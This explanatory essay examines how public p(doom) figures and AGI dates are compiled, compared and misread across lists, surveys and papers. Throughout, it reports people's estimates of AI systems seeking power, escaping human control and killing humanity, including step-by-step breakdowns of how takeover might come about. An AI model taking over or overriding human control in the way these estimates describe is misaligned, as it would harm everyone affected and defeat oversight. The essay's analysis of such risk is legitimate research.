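# Public statements of AI doom probabilities and AGI dates: what compiled lists can show

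## What the two numbers are and why people compare them

P(doom) is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe. An AGI date is the year, or range of years, in which a person says artificial general intelligence will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Researchers, executives, journalists and podcast hosts have publicly given both kinds of figure, and other people have compiled them into tables or charts with a number beside each name. One person's p(doom) and AGI date together make a statement pair. With a few dozen such pairs, it seems possible to check whether people who expect AGI sooner also think doom is more likely.

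### What a p(doom) expresses

A p(doom) is a statement of belief. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a hunch about a sports match. Someone who thinks a team has a 20 percent chance of winning regards 4 to 1 against as fair odds, even if the two teams have never met. Likewise, people who give a p(doom) of 20 percent have not calculated it from past extinctions, and they seldom have a formal model behind it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, as telling CNN that anyone offering such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling".

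The argument for using a number anyway is that words are even vaguer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when asked for her p(doom). When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said he was optimistic on Lex Fridman's podcast, then added that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

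Some people who give a probability of doom mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over its own affairs. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* separates the deaths of billions, the end of the human species, and "existential disaster", the loss of much or all of the future's potential value. An existential disaster need not kill everyone, since people might survive indefinitely under machines they cannot overrule. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay urging people to drop the term, imagined Alice saying 90 percent and meaning loss of control, while Bob says 5 percent and means that everyone dies. Both think loss of control very likely, but someone who saw only their numbers would conclude that they disagree sharply.

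Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to p(doom) estimates altogether. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate how many children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his sums against the same records. A p(doom) can't be checked or corrected that way, because human extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. If someone says 30 percent and AI turns out well, the outcome doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. This is a serious objection to treating a p(doom) as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker objection to a paired list, which compares beliefs with other beliefs. Still, a number that no evidence corrects can drift, and AISafety.info concedes that people's figures may move with whatever is on their minds that day. Such drift will blur any relation between the doom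 figures and the dates.

### From a forum comment to the front page

The earliest traced use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, whose members like to state their beliefs as explicit probabilities. Tyler wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. His comment was not specifically about AI, and his example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

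The term p(doom) was an inside joke for years. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers, including the Turing Award winners Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. Cosmos Institute links the rise to an open letter that researchers signed that year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a Bay Area workshop where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). In June 2025, Axios described p(doom) as a term that both critics and optimists used.

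The idea reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, and he said this could happen before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the post at length. By September 10 it had passed 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly confirmed some of his assertions. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026),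 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

The new audience understood the number differently from insiders. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10 percent p(doom) can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology when used inside a laboratory, but people outside compared it to the risk they would accept from an airplane. Some coverage also misreported the figure. Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* reported that Hubinger thought the chance was *under* 10 percent, the reverse of what he had written. A compiler working from that article instead of his post would have listed him below 10 percent instead of above it.

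Both men added that current models do not threaten extinction, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported. They fear systems that nobody has built yet, so their concern depends partly on when those systems arrive. Yet neither of the two most widely repeated remarks makes a statement pair, because Coxon's gives a deadline but no probability, and Hubinger's gives both, but he did not say when he expects AGI.

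### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI given at the start is common, but there is no agreed test for it. "Any cognitive task a human can do" does not specify which human (an average adult, or the best specialist in each field), whether the machine must match that person on every task or only on most, or whether it must succeed in a real job or only in a trial. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI, and could give dates a decade apart even if they agreed completely about the next ten years of technology.

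People also disagree about whether AGI will arrive at all. Fortune (2023) described experts as split, with some expecting AGI to take decades and others saying it may never be possible. An answer of "never" gives no year to compare. There is similar disagreement about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, which many people treat as the stage after AGI and some treat as the real source of danger. Scripps News called it a milestone "with no benchmark" that some researchers believe AI has already reached and others believe it never will. Someone whose p(doom) concerns superintelligence may give a date only for AGI, so the two figures describe different events.

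### Reading the figures

An *unconditional* probability covers everything that might happen, including the possibility that nobody builds AGI. A *conditional* one assumes something first, usually that AGI or superintelligence exists. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the two fit together like this, where the bar means "given":

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

A person who thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 20 percent chance of leading to doom if it does, has a conditional figure of 20 percent and an unconditional figure of 10 percent for the same period. They could give either figure in an interview as "my p(doom)". Bengio's July 2023 estimate of around 20 percent combined probabilities like these. His inputs included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology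 against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives a little over 25 percent, close to his answer but not equal to it.

The *horizon* is the period a probability covers. King listed "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the things people mean by p(doom), alongside versions conditional on AGI and on superintelligence. Marcus takes the usual meaning to be extinction within about the next hundred years. Fridman put his figure at about 10 percent in 2025 and, according to King, apparently means at any point in the indefinite future. Hubinger's ">10%" is a much more alarming claim than Fridman's "10%", although the two look similar on a list, because it covers only ten years rather than all future time.

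A *median date* is the year by which a person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 percent by 2036 and 75 percent by 2055. Their median date is 2036, but they would not be very surprised if AGI arrived by 2030 or still had not arrived by 2055. A headline that gives a single year leaves out this spread, and it is often unclear whether the speaker meant a median.

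*Correlation* measures how far two sets of numbers move together. The ordinary coefficient uses raw values, which is awkward here because both sets have long tails. Public p(doom)s range from 0 (venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.99 percent (AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy), and they tend to bunch near the bottom. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the mean answer was about 14 percent and the median was 5, which suggests that a minority of high answers pulled up the average. For AGI dates, the tail comes from a few people who say 2100 or later.

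A *rank correlation* (Spearman's coefficient is the usual one) throws away the distances and keeps the order. It sorts the people by date, sorts them again by p(doom), and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for exactly reversed ones. Take three invented people:

| Person | AGI date | p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 60% |
| B | 2035 | 20% |
| C | 2060 | 5% |

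The earliest date goes with the highest p(doom) and the latest with the lowest, so the rank correlation is -1. The ordinary correlation coefficient is about -0.84. If C says 2200 instead of 2060, the ordinary coefficient weakens to about -0.74, but the rank correlation stays at -1 because the order hasn't changed. This stability is useful when the remote dates are mostly guesswork. Ranking can also include "never", which goes last. But some answers can't be ranked against each other. Hubinger's ">10%", for example, might be above or below someone else's 20 percent.

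The sign of the correlation is easy to misread. Later dates are larger numbers, so a negative correlation means that people who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher probabilities of doom.

### One belief or two

Survey totals cannot show whether the people who expect AGI soon are also the ones who worry about catastrophe. Fortune's 2023 article cited a Stanford publication in which 57 percent of researchers said that AI research was moving quickly towards AGI, and 36 percent said that entrusting advanced AI with important decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Those percentages would be the same whether all or none of the 36 percent were also in the 57 percent. Finding out requires both answers from each person, which is why lists that pair them are attractive even when the answers come from scattered interviews.

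Whether "soon" and "dangerous" are one belief or two affects how an outsider should treat the warnings. If they are one belief, perhaps a general impression that AI is powerful, then a run of failed AGI dates should make the doom estimates somewhat less credible too. If they are two beliefs with separate reasons, showing that AGI is thirty years off does not show that it will be safe. Many of the people concerned insist on the second reading, though critics mock them for predicting that AGI is just around the corner. The case "isn't about imminence", the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Russell is right that an argument that advanced AI would be hard to control does not need a date, but this leaves open whether the people who accept that argument also tend to hold early dates.

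When people expect AGI also affects their p(doom) arithmetically. Two researchers might both give a 20 percent chance of extinction within the decade if AGI arrives in that time, while one thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and the other 10 percent. If AGI is the only route to extinction they consider, their unconditional p(doom) over the decade should be 18 percent and 2 percent. On a compiled list, the researcher with the earlier date would look nine times as worried, and many such pairs would produce a correlation between early AGI dates and high p(doom), even though the researchers agreed about how dangerous AGI would be.

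## The existing lists and how they are made

Existing lists give either p(doom) estimates or AGI dates. Nobody seems to maintain a sourced list with both for each person, so anyone who wants both has to join lists that different people made under different rules. Those rules determine, for example, whether a compiler records "10 to 90 percent" as 50 percent, as a range, or not at all.

### One figure beside each name

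The longest list of p(doom)s is a table that volunteer editors keep in an online encyclopedia's article on the term. On November 29, 2026, it listed 39 people, each with a p(doom), a reference and a short description of who they are. Most entries also had a date. The article gives no rule for who belongs in the table, but in practice the editors need a figure and a source, such as a magazine profile, a podcast or a post on X. Four of the figures come from one podcast, Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates*.

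The editors copy most answers in whatever form the person gave them. Only 16 of the 39 entries are single numbers. Another 14 are ranges, some of them very wide, such as the 10–90% listed for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The other nine are one-sided bounds such as "<1%" or ">80%". Two of these bounds seem to rest on remarks that contained no percentage. The footnotes quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as calling the risk "big enough to take seriously" and "worth researching really carefully". Both are listed as ">0%", which can be ranked only against an answer of zero.

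The footnotes also give time horizons and conditions. Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty covers the next 100 years, and the 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Anyone who copies only the p(doom) column loses this information. Nine rows, including those for Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have no date. Where the table does give a date, it is not always the date of the remark. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is dated May 2025, but its reference leads to a 2011 interview.

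The other well-known list is the *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. In May 2026 the list included 22 named people and four groups, such as machine learning researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions). It also included five physical dangers for comparison: one pull and ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The percentages link to their sources. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is on the list, and the page ends with an appeal to join.

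The comparison rows are there to persuade. Anyone can work out that a single pull in Russian roulette kills one time in six, or about 17 percent, but no p(doom) can be calculated so directly. The shark figure covers one year, whereas many of the p(doom)s beside it have no stated time horizon, which PauseAI admits in its introduction makes comparison "a bit difficult". The extra rows do no harm to the data, because a compiler can delete them.

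PauseAI sorts its list from the highest figure to the lowest and seems to place each range by its midpoint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a range of 10 to 25 percent, with a midpoint of 17.5. That puts him just above the row for a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, while Lina Khan, at 15 percent, is just below it. Leike and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, both have ranges of 10 to 90 percent and appear among the people who said 50 percent. But Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 or above 90 percent. Placing him at the midpoint treats the range of opinions he found reasonable as his own estimate.

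*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, which was probably the source of one of PauseAI's group rows, handled ranges the opposite way. Its chart shows respondents as single points, placed by their answers to two questions, and omits one person who answered with intervals, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9.

PauseAI also replaces old entries without keeping a record on the page. In an older copy of its list, PauseAI described Geoffrey Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI stays unregulated. In the newer note, it quotes him as recently saying "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and adds that he had earlier mentioned 10 percent. The older copy specified that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, meant AI takeover, but the newer one has no note for him. Two people who copy the list a year apart could therefore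 get different data without being able to tell what changed.

Smaller lists appear often. Axios listed figures person by person in an explainer on September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called bardoonii compiled figures from AI safety podcasts and acknowledged that skeptics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rarely appear on those shows.

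### Lists that record which question was answered

Some compilers try to show which outcome each probability refers to. In the chart in Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page of AI scenarios, the shape of each marker shows what the person was estimating: that AI kills everyone, that it ends or permanently subjugates humanity, that people lose control of it, or that things go very badly.

Globaia also has the strictest entry rule of these lists. It plots a value only if the person stated it, and it removed figures that it could not trace to the person's own words. It has a separate band for quotes from people who have spoken about the risk without giving a number. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that the person has revised. The strict entry rule makes the list shorter but more useful for pairing, since each remaining figure comes with its wording, date and citation.

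Globaia tries to fix the horizon problem as well, for forecasts that have an end date. If P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the chance in any one year, then over 75 years:

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

Superforecasters in one tournament gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3 percent, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. If we use ten years instead of 75, Hubinger's 10 percent comes to about 1 in 95 a year. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but hardly anyone who fears AGI believes this, because they expect most of the danger to come after AGI exists. The formula also does not work for questions with no end date, so Globaia could not convert the 10 percent median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers.

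The table in AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* is older, last changed in December 2023, and draws heavily on an earlier database by Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis. It covers people who work on AI safety. A column headed "What is Estimated?" describes each estimate, and the entries differ a great deal. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI systems that seek power, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Paul Christiano, later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated how much worse the future is in expectation because of failures to align AI, which isn't the probability of an event.

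The AI Impacts list allows several rows per person, so it has 25 rows for 15 people. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has three, all from one 2019 conversation about the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm. He put it at 60 to 70 percent without any safety work, 30 to 40 percent with a typical amount, and 10 to 20 percent with the best. Someone compiling a list with one row per person would have to pick one of these, and the choice would determine whether he appeared among the most worried people or the least worried.

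A final column, "Most Recent?", helps with that choice. Despite its heading, a "Yes" marks the person's latest known best guess, not a conditional figure. The newest row for Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gives a 33 to 70 percent chance of extinction if nobody tries to address the problem. AI Impacts marks that row "No" and marks his 5 percent estimate from the year before "Yes". Filtering for "Yes" leaves exactly one row for each of the 15 people, as a paired list requires.

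AI Impacts describes its page as an early draft that may contain errors, and says that many of the people listed called their own estimates quick or unstable. Outsiders can't check its source for the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which is a Slack channel and a private conversation. Globaia's rule would presumably exclude him unless he had said the same thing in public.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which William Leiss and Richard Smith made to accompany their book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, sorts people by how they reason about controlling AI. The four groups, in order, are people who think external controls are enough, those who think the problem is serious but solvable, those who think external controls are inadequate, and those who think alignment is unsolvable. If someone gave a range, the chart shows the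 whole range. A dot marks anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI, which Leiss and Smith call an observation about professional constraints and not an accusation of dishonesty.

The grouping puts the reasons next to the numbers, but it requires much more judgment from the compiler than copying "20 percent" from an interview. Two compilers could easily disagree about whether a speaker thinks external controls are inadequate. The source note refers in general terms to published interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements.

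### Quotations without numbers

Many influential people have never given a percentage, so some compilers collect quotations instead. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* has dated quotations from nine people and no column for numbers. AI Impacts warns that the list has "strong selection bias, both in who is quoted and which words".

Keeping several quotations for each person makes changes of mind easy to see. A table that lists only Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent estimate, for example, leaves out how his view changed. In 2018 he said he was not concerned about an existential threat from superintelligent AI, because such scenarios did not fit the way researchers built AI. By May 2023 he was telling the *Financial Times* that if experts disagree about whether AI could be dangerous, "we must act to protect ourselves".

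*A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, covers the leaders of large technology companies, whose views he thought reporters had neglected. He gives long extracts with dates and context, and invites readers to send him anything he missed. He notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin does not appear to have said anything in public on the subject. Few of the statements include a number. In October 2023, Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization, counting misuse and conflict as well as failures of the AI itself. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term and gave no figure. The encyclopedia table still has a current entry for him because in September 2025 he spoke of a 25 percent chance that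 things go really badly.

Lovely's extracts include remarks about timing and danger together, which the numerical lists miss. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Both remarks separate an early arrival from a disaster, so they count against the idea that the two beliefs always go together. Neither remark gives a year or a percentage, so neither can be used to calculate a correlation.

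The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another collection, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It includes signatories of the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a note of concern about assigning a p(doom) at all. The lists still give Yudkowsky's p(doom) as more than 95 percent.

### Lists of AGI dates

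AGI dates have attracted less careful list-making. The best review covers groups instead of individuals. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares five groups by the year by which each gives AGI a 25 percent chance of having arrived:

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by |
| --- | --- |
| Leaders of AI companies (2025) | 2026 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (2025) | 2027 |
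| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters (2023) | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters in a tournament (2022) | 2047 |

Two more columns give each group's strengths and weaknesses. Company leaders, for instance, can see the next generation of systems but have an incentive to hype their work. A compiler has to be careful with the dates, because they are not medians. In February 2026 the Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The summary table still gave 2027 instead of 2029, although 80,000 Hours had already put the newer figure in the main text.

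*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) includes a table of six named individuals and one team, with dates ranging from 2026–2027 for Amodei to 2040–2050 or later for LeCun. Its source column has entries such as "Interviews (2025)" and "Various statements (2025)", which are too vague to identify a particular remark. The notes are little more useful. Amodei's range is labelled a "conservative timeline", although it starts earlier than any other in the table.

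Provenance is even weaker in *AGI Predicted Dates*, a web page with two tables that OpenAI's tools generated. One came from the chatbot model GPT-4o and the other from Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The page does include the prompt for the first table, along with the chatbot's closing offer to embed the links. The references give titles, outlets and dates.

The GPT-4o and Deep Research tables have 13 rows each. Legg's date is 2028 in one and 2037 in the other. Both could be right, because he gave AGI a 50 percent chance by the first year and an 80 percent chance by the second, but anyone who copied only the years would conclude that he had changed his forecast by nine years. The tables contradict each other on the median answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, which is 2040 in the GPT-4o table and 2059 in the Deep Research table. 80,000 Hours supports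 the later year, since it reports that the median fell by 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which implies a 2022 median of about 2060. Generated tables can be useful for finding leads, but someone still has to look up each remark before using it.

### Where both figures appear

The closest thing to a paired list of named people is *A Richly Interactive AGI Alignment Chart*, from 2022. It places people by two questions, "AGI when?" and "AGI safe?" Its maker took the idea from earlier charts by Rob Bensinger and Michaël Trazzi that he said dealt with the same questions. (Bensinger later made a template on which people could mark their own probabilities.) People could add themselves to the interactive chart by logging in with Twitter. The maker placed others using their public predictions or his "own crude guestimates".

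Those guesses looked the same on the chart as positions that people had chosen for themselves. A commenter questioned the entries for Christiano and Hassabis and suggested leaving out people for whom there was no data, or at least marking the guesses. The maker agreed to adjust Christiano's entry and said he might mark guesses later. Guesses are especially harmful in a chart with two axes because they can create the correlation that a reader hopes to test. A chart maker who believes that worried people expect AGI soon will tend to place a worried person at an early date. A position on an axis of how safe AGI will be is also not quite a p(doom), because the person may never have stated a probability.

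Some pairs are hidden inside single sources. The inputs to Bengio's 2023 estimate, for example, give him a median date of about 2033 to go with his p(doom). The AI Impacts table page has two more partial cases, because it shows how Carlsmith and Wildeford worked out their figures. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities. The first was a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that is advanced and can plan and act strategically. The other five covered the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of aligning them, and the steps from a system that seeks power to a permanent catastrophe:

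0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

So his unconditional figure was about 5 percent, and his figure assuming such systems become feasible was about 8 percent (0.05 divided by 0.65). Wildeford instead listed possible futures and added up the probabilities of the bad ones. He gave a 22 percent chance that nobody develops very capable AI this century, and his bad AI outcomes total about 25 percent, or roughly 32 percent if very capable AI arrives. Neither breakdown gives an exact median date, and both men have since changed their estimates. But each man's two figures come from one line of reasoning with one horizon, which no joined list can offer. A compiler who goes back to the original essays would probably find more cases like these.

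Joining lists is much quicker and gives seven pairs in a few minutes. All six individuals in El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's table also have a row in the encyclopedia table, and so does Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the team's forecast. But not all seven pairs are good. The only p(doom) listed for Altman and Hassabis is ">0%". Kokotajlo's own p(doom) is paired with a date from a scenario by five authors. The date table also doesn't identify the remarks behind it, so nobody can check whether a person's two figures come from the same year.

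### From lists into papers

Compiled lists also draw on one another. Globaia refers its readers to PauseAI and to the encyclopedia. In March 2024 Yampolskiy posted on X that he put his probability of doom at 99.999999 percent, and he linked to PauseAI's list. The encyclopedia's editors then cited his post as the source for the upper end of his range.

The figures have reached academic economics as well. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took estimates for eight people and one group of superforecasters from PauseAI. They split doom into steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within some period with probability p₁ and then takes over with probability p₂. After that, its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃, or they start out right but it cannot correct them when circumstances change, with probability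 p₄:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Beside each person's p(doom), Growiec and Prettner printed values for the four steps that roughly reproduce it. With 0.5 for all four, for example, the formula gives 19 percent, close to Bengio's 20. Growiec and Prettner chose these values themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. Someone looking for statement pairs could still easily mistake the p₁ column for each person's forecast of AGI, as it gives 1 for Amodei and Musk, 0.7 for Hinton and 0.5 for LeCun. Correlating these values with the p(doom)s would only measure how the two economists chose them. A separate passage of the paper reviews forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Only Kokotajlo appears in both places, with 2027 as his team's date and 70 percent as his p(doom).

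Conditions and second thoughts tend to disappear as figures move from list to paper. PauseAI's note on Hinton mentions both "Kinda 50-50" and the earlier 10 percent, but in the paper he is simply at 50 percent. This does little damage to the paper's argument. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom) and ask instead how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster growth. A correlation across a few dozen names is more exposed, because the same people have different figures in different places:

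| Person | AI Impacts (2023) | Growiec and Prettner, from PauseAI (2026) | Encyclopedia table (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | not included | 5–50% |
| Paul Christiano | 10% | about 50% | 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | not included | 50% | 10–20%, or >50% |
| Elon Musk | not included | 10–20% | about 10–30% |

Hinton has two figures in the encyclopedia table because he gave more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what other people think. If a compiler uses the paper, Hinton ranks well above Musk. If the compiler takes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent from the encyclopedia and uses midpoints, he ranks below Musk, with 15 percent to Musk's 20.

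## Turning a doom remark into a number

Hinton can rank above or below Musk depending on how a compiler turns their remarks into numbers. The compiler decides which outcome each person meant, what the estimate assumes, what period it covers, whether it is the person's own judgement, and how to handle a range or a bound. Reading the original remark usually settles some of these questions, so it is worth finding even when a list links only to a news story.

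### Which outcome

The encyclopedia table lists Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 50 percent, but he published separate estimates for several bad outcomes in April 2023, after people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. In those estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build, 7% for later systems that AI builds |
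| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% in a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Any of these could go in a column headed "p(doom)". If doom means an existential catastrophe, the right figure is 46 percent, and the encyclopedia's 50 is close enough. If it means mass death, the figure is 20 percent. A footnote in the encyclopedia gives about 20 percent each for takeover and "human extinction", but Christiano's 20 percent was for the death of more than half of humanity. He admitted in the comments that he had been imprecise about the difference.

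The press had the same trouble reducing a remark to one number. On the *Bankless* podcast, also in 2023, Christiano gave a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported both and put 50 percent in the headline. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of the takeover range instead. A compiler working from headlines would have recorded either 50 or 20 percent for the same interview, depending on the article.

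A remark sometimes describes a narrower outcome than it seems to. An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", and she said about 20 percent, off the top of her head. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists her answer among other researchers' estimates of catastrophe. But AI could kill one person, or a great many people, without ending the species, so her answer probably belongs in a note.

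### Conditional on what

According to the encyclopedia's footnote, Geoffrey Irving's 50 percent applies if somebody creates superintelligence. But in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because people develop AI smarter than humans, which reads as an unconditional forecast.

For Irving the difference is small, because he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Now take someone who gives superintelligence only a 50 percent chance of ever arriving, and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. This person's unconditional figure is 25 percent. An editor who adds or drops an "if" would therefore hardly change Irving's entry but would double or halve the skeptic's. Mixing the two kinds of figure does most damage to the entries of people who doubt that AGI is coming, and they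 are the people a paired list most needs to get right. (Bengio's 20 percent has the opposite problem from a bare conditional, since it already includes his AGI forecast.)

An estimate can also assume a certain level of effort to prevent the disaster. Christiano's 2023 figures assumed realistic efforts. When a commenter asked about a world without them, he raised his estimate of a takeover by human-built AI from 15 percent to about 50 percent. In November 2026, he put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hoped they would do better, but thought the risk was exceptionally high even with realistic policy.

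That coin flip and the encyclopedia's 50 percent differ in both outcome and condition, so the match between them can't show that his view stayed the same over three eventful years. The 2023 estimate most comparable to the coin flip is the 50 percent for a world that makes no effort, which no list uses as his main figure.

### By when

Evan Hubinger's ">10%" is the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, so it runs to September 2036. A compiler who wants everyone's figure for 2100 would have to extrapolate. With a constant yearly risk, 10 percent in the first decade would grow to about 54 percent by 2100, because 1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54. If all the danger fell in the first decade, the figure would stay at 10 percent. Hubinger favors neither assumption in his post, so the 2100 figure would come mostly from the compiler's own choice between them.

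A lower bound can still be useful without conversion. If humanity dies out by 2036, it has also died out by 2100, so a chance above 10 percent for the decade is above 10 percent for the longer period too. The bound also holds for broader outcomes such as existential catastrophe, which includes extinction. Upper bounds carry over from long periods to short ones. The founder of 15.ai, a speech-generation website, put extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, so the same person's chance for 2036 must also be below 1 percent. Hubinger therefore gives the higher chance at either date, although the two answered different questions.

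Hinton's figures can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. In late 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". At a constant yearly risk, 10 percent in ten years comes to 27 percent in thirty, which is above his earlier range, even though the percentages alone might suggest he had become less worried.

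Some horizons begin when AGI arrives. Shane Legg's 5 to 50 percent was for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and most of Christiano's estimates cover the ten years after powerful AI. A compiler needs the speaker's AGI date to convert either horizon to calendar years. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50 percent over "an undefined time period", so the compiler should leave his horizon blank.

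### Whose judgement

Another problem is that Hinton's remark to the BBC is weaker than an estimate of his own. Hubinger's number was in the news that week, and Hinton called a 10 percent estimate reasonable while insisting that nobody knows how to make one.

He had been more explicit in June 2024, in a question session with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Both of his figures in the encyclopedia table come from that session. The figure above 50 percent is his independent impression, and the 10 to 20 percent figure is his all-things-considered view.

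Someone deciding how much to spend on safety should probably use the all-things-considered view. The independent impression is more informative for a list that pairs p(doom)s with AGI dates, because the lower, all-things-considered figure partly reflects the opinions of colleagues who may also be on the list. If everyone adjusted towards everyone else, their p(doom)s would bunch together and any link with their AGI dates would be harder to see.

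Very few other people say which kind of figure they are giving. A compiler who uses Hinton's impression and everyone else's figures as stated may be listing his unadjusted view beside other people's adjusted ones. It seems safer to use 10 to 20 percent as his main entry and then repeat the calculation with the higher number.

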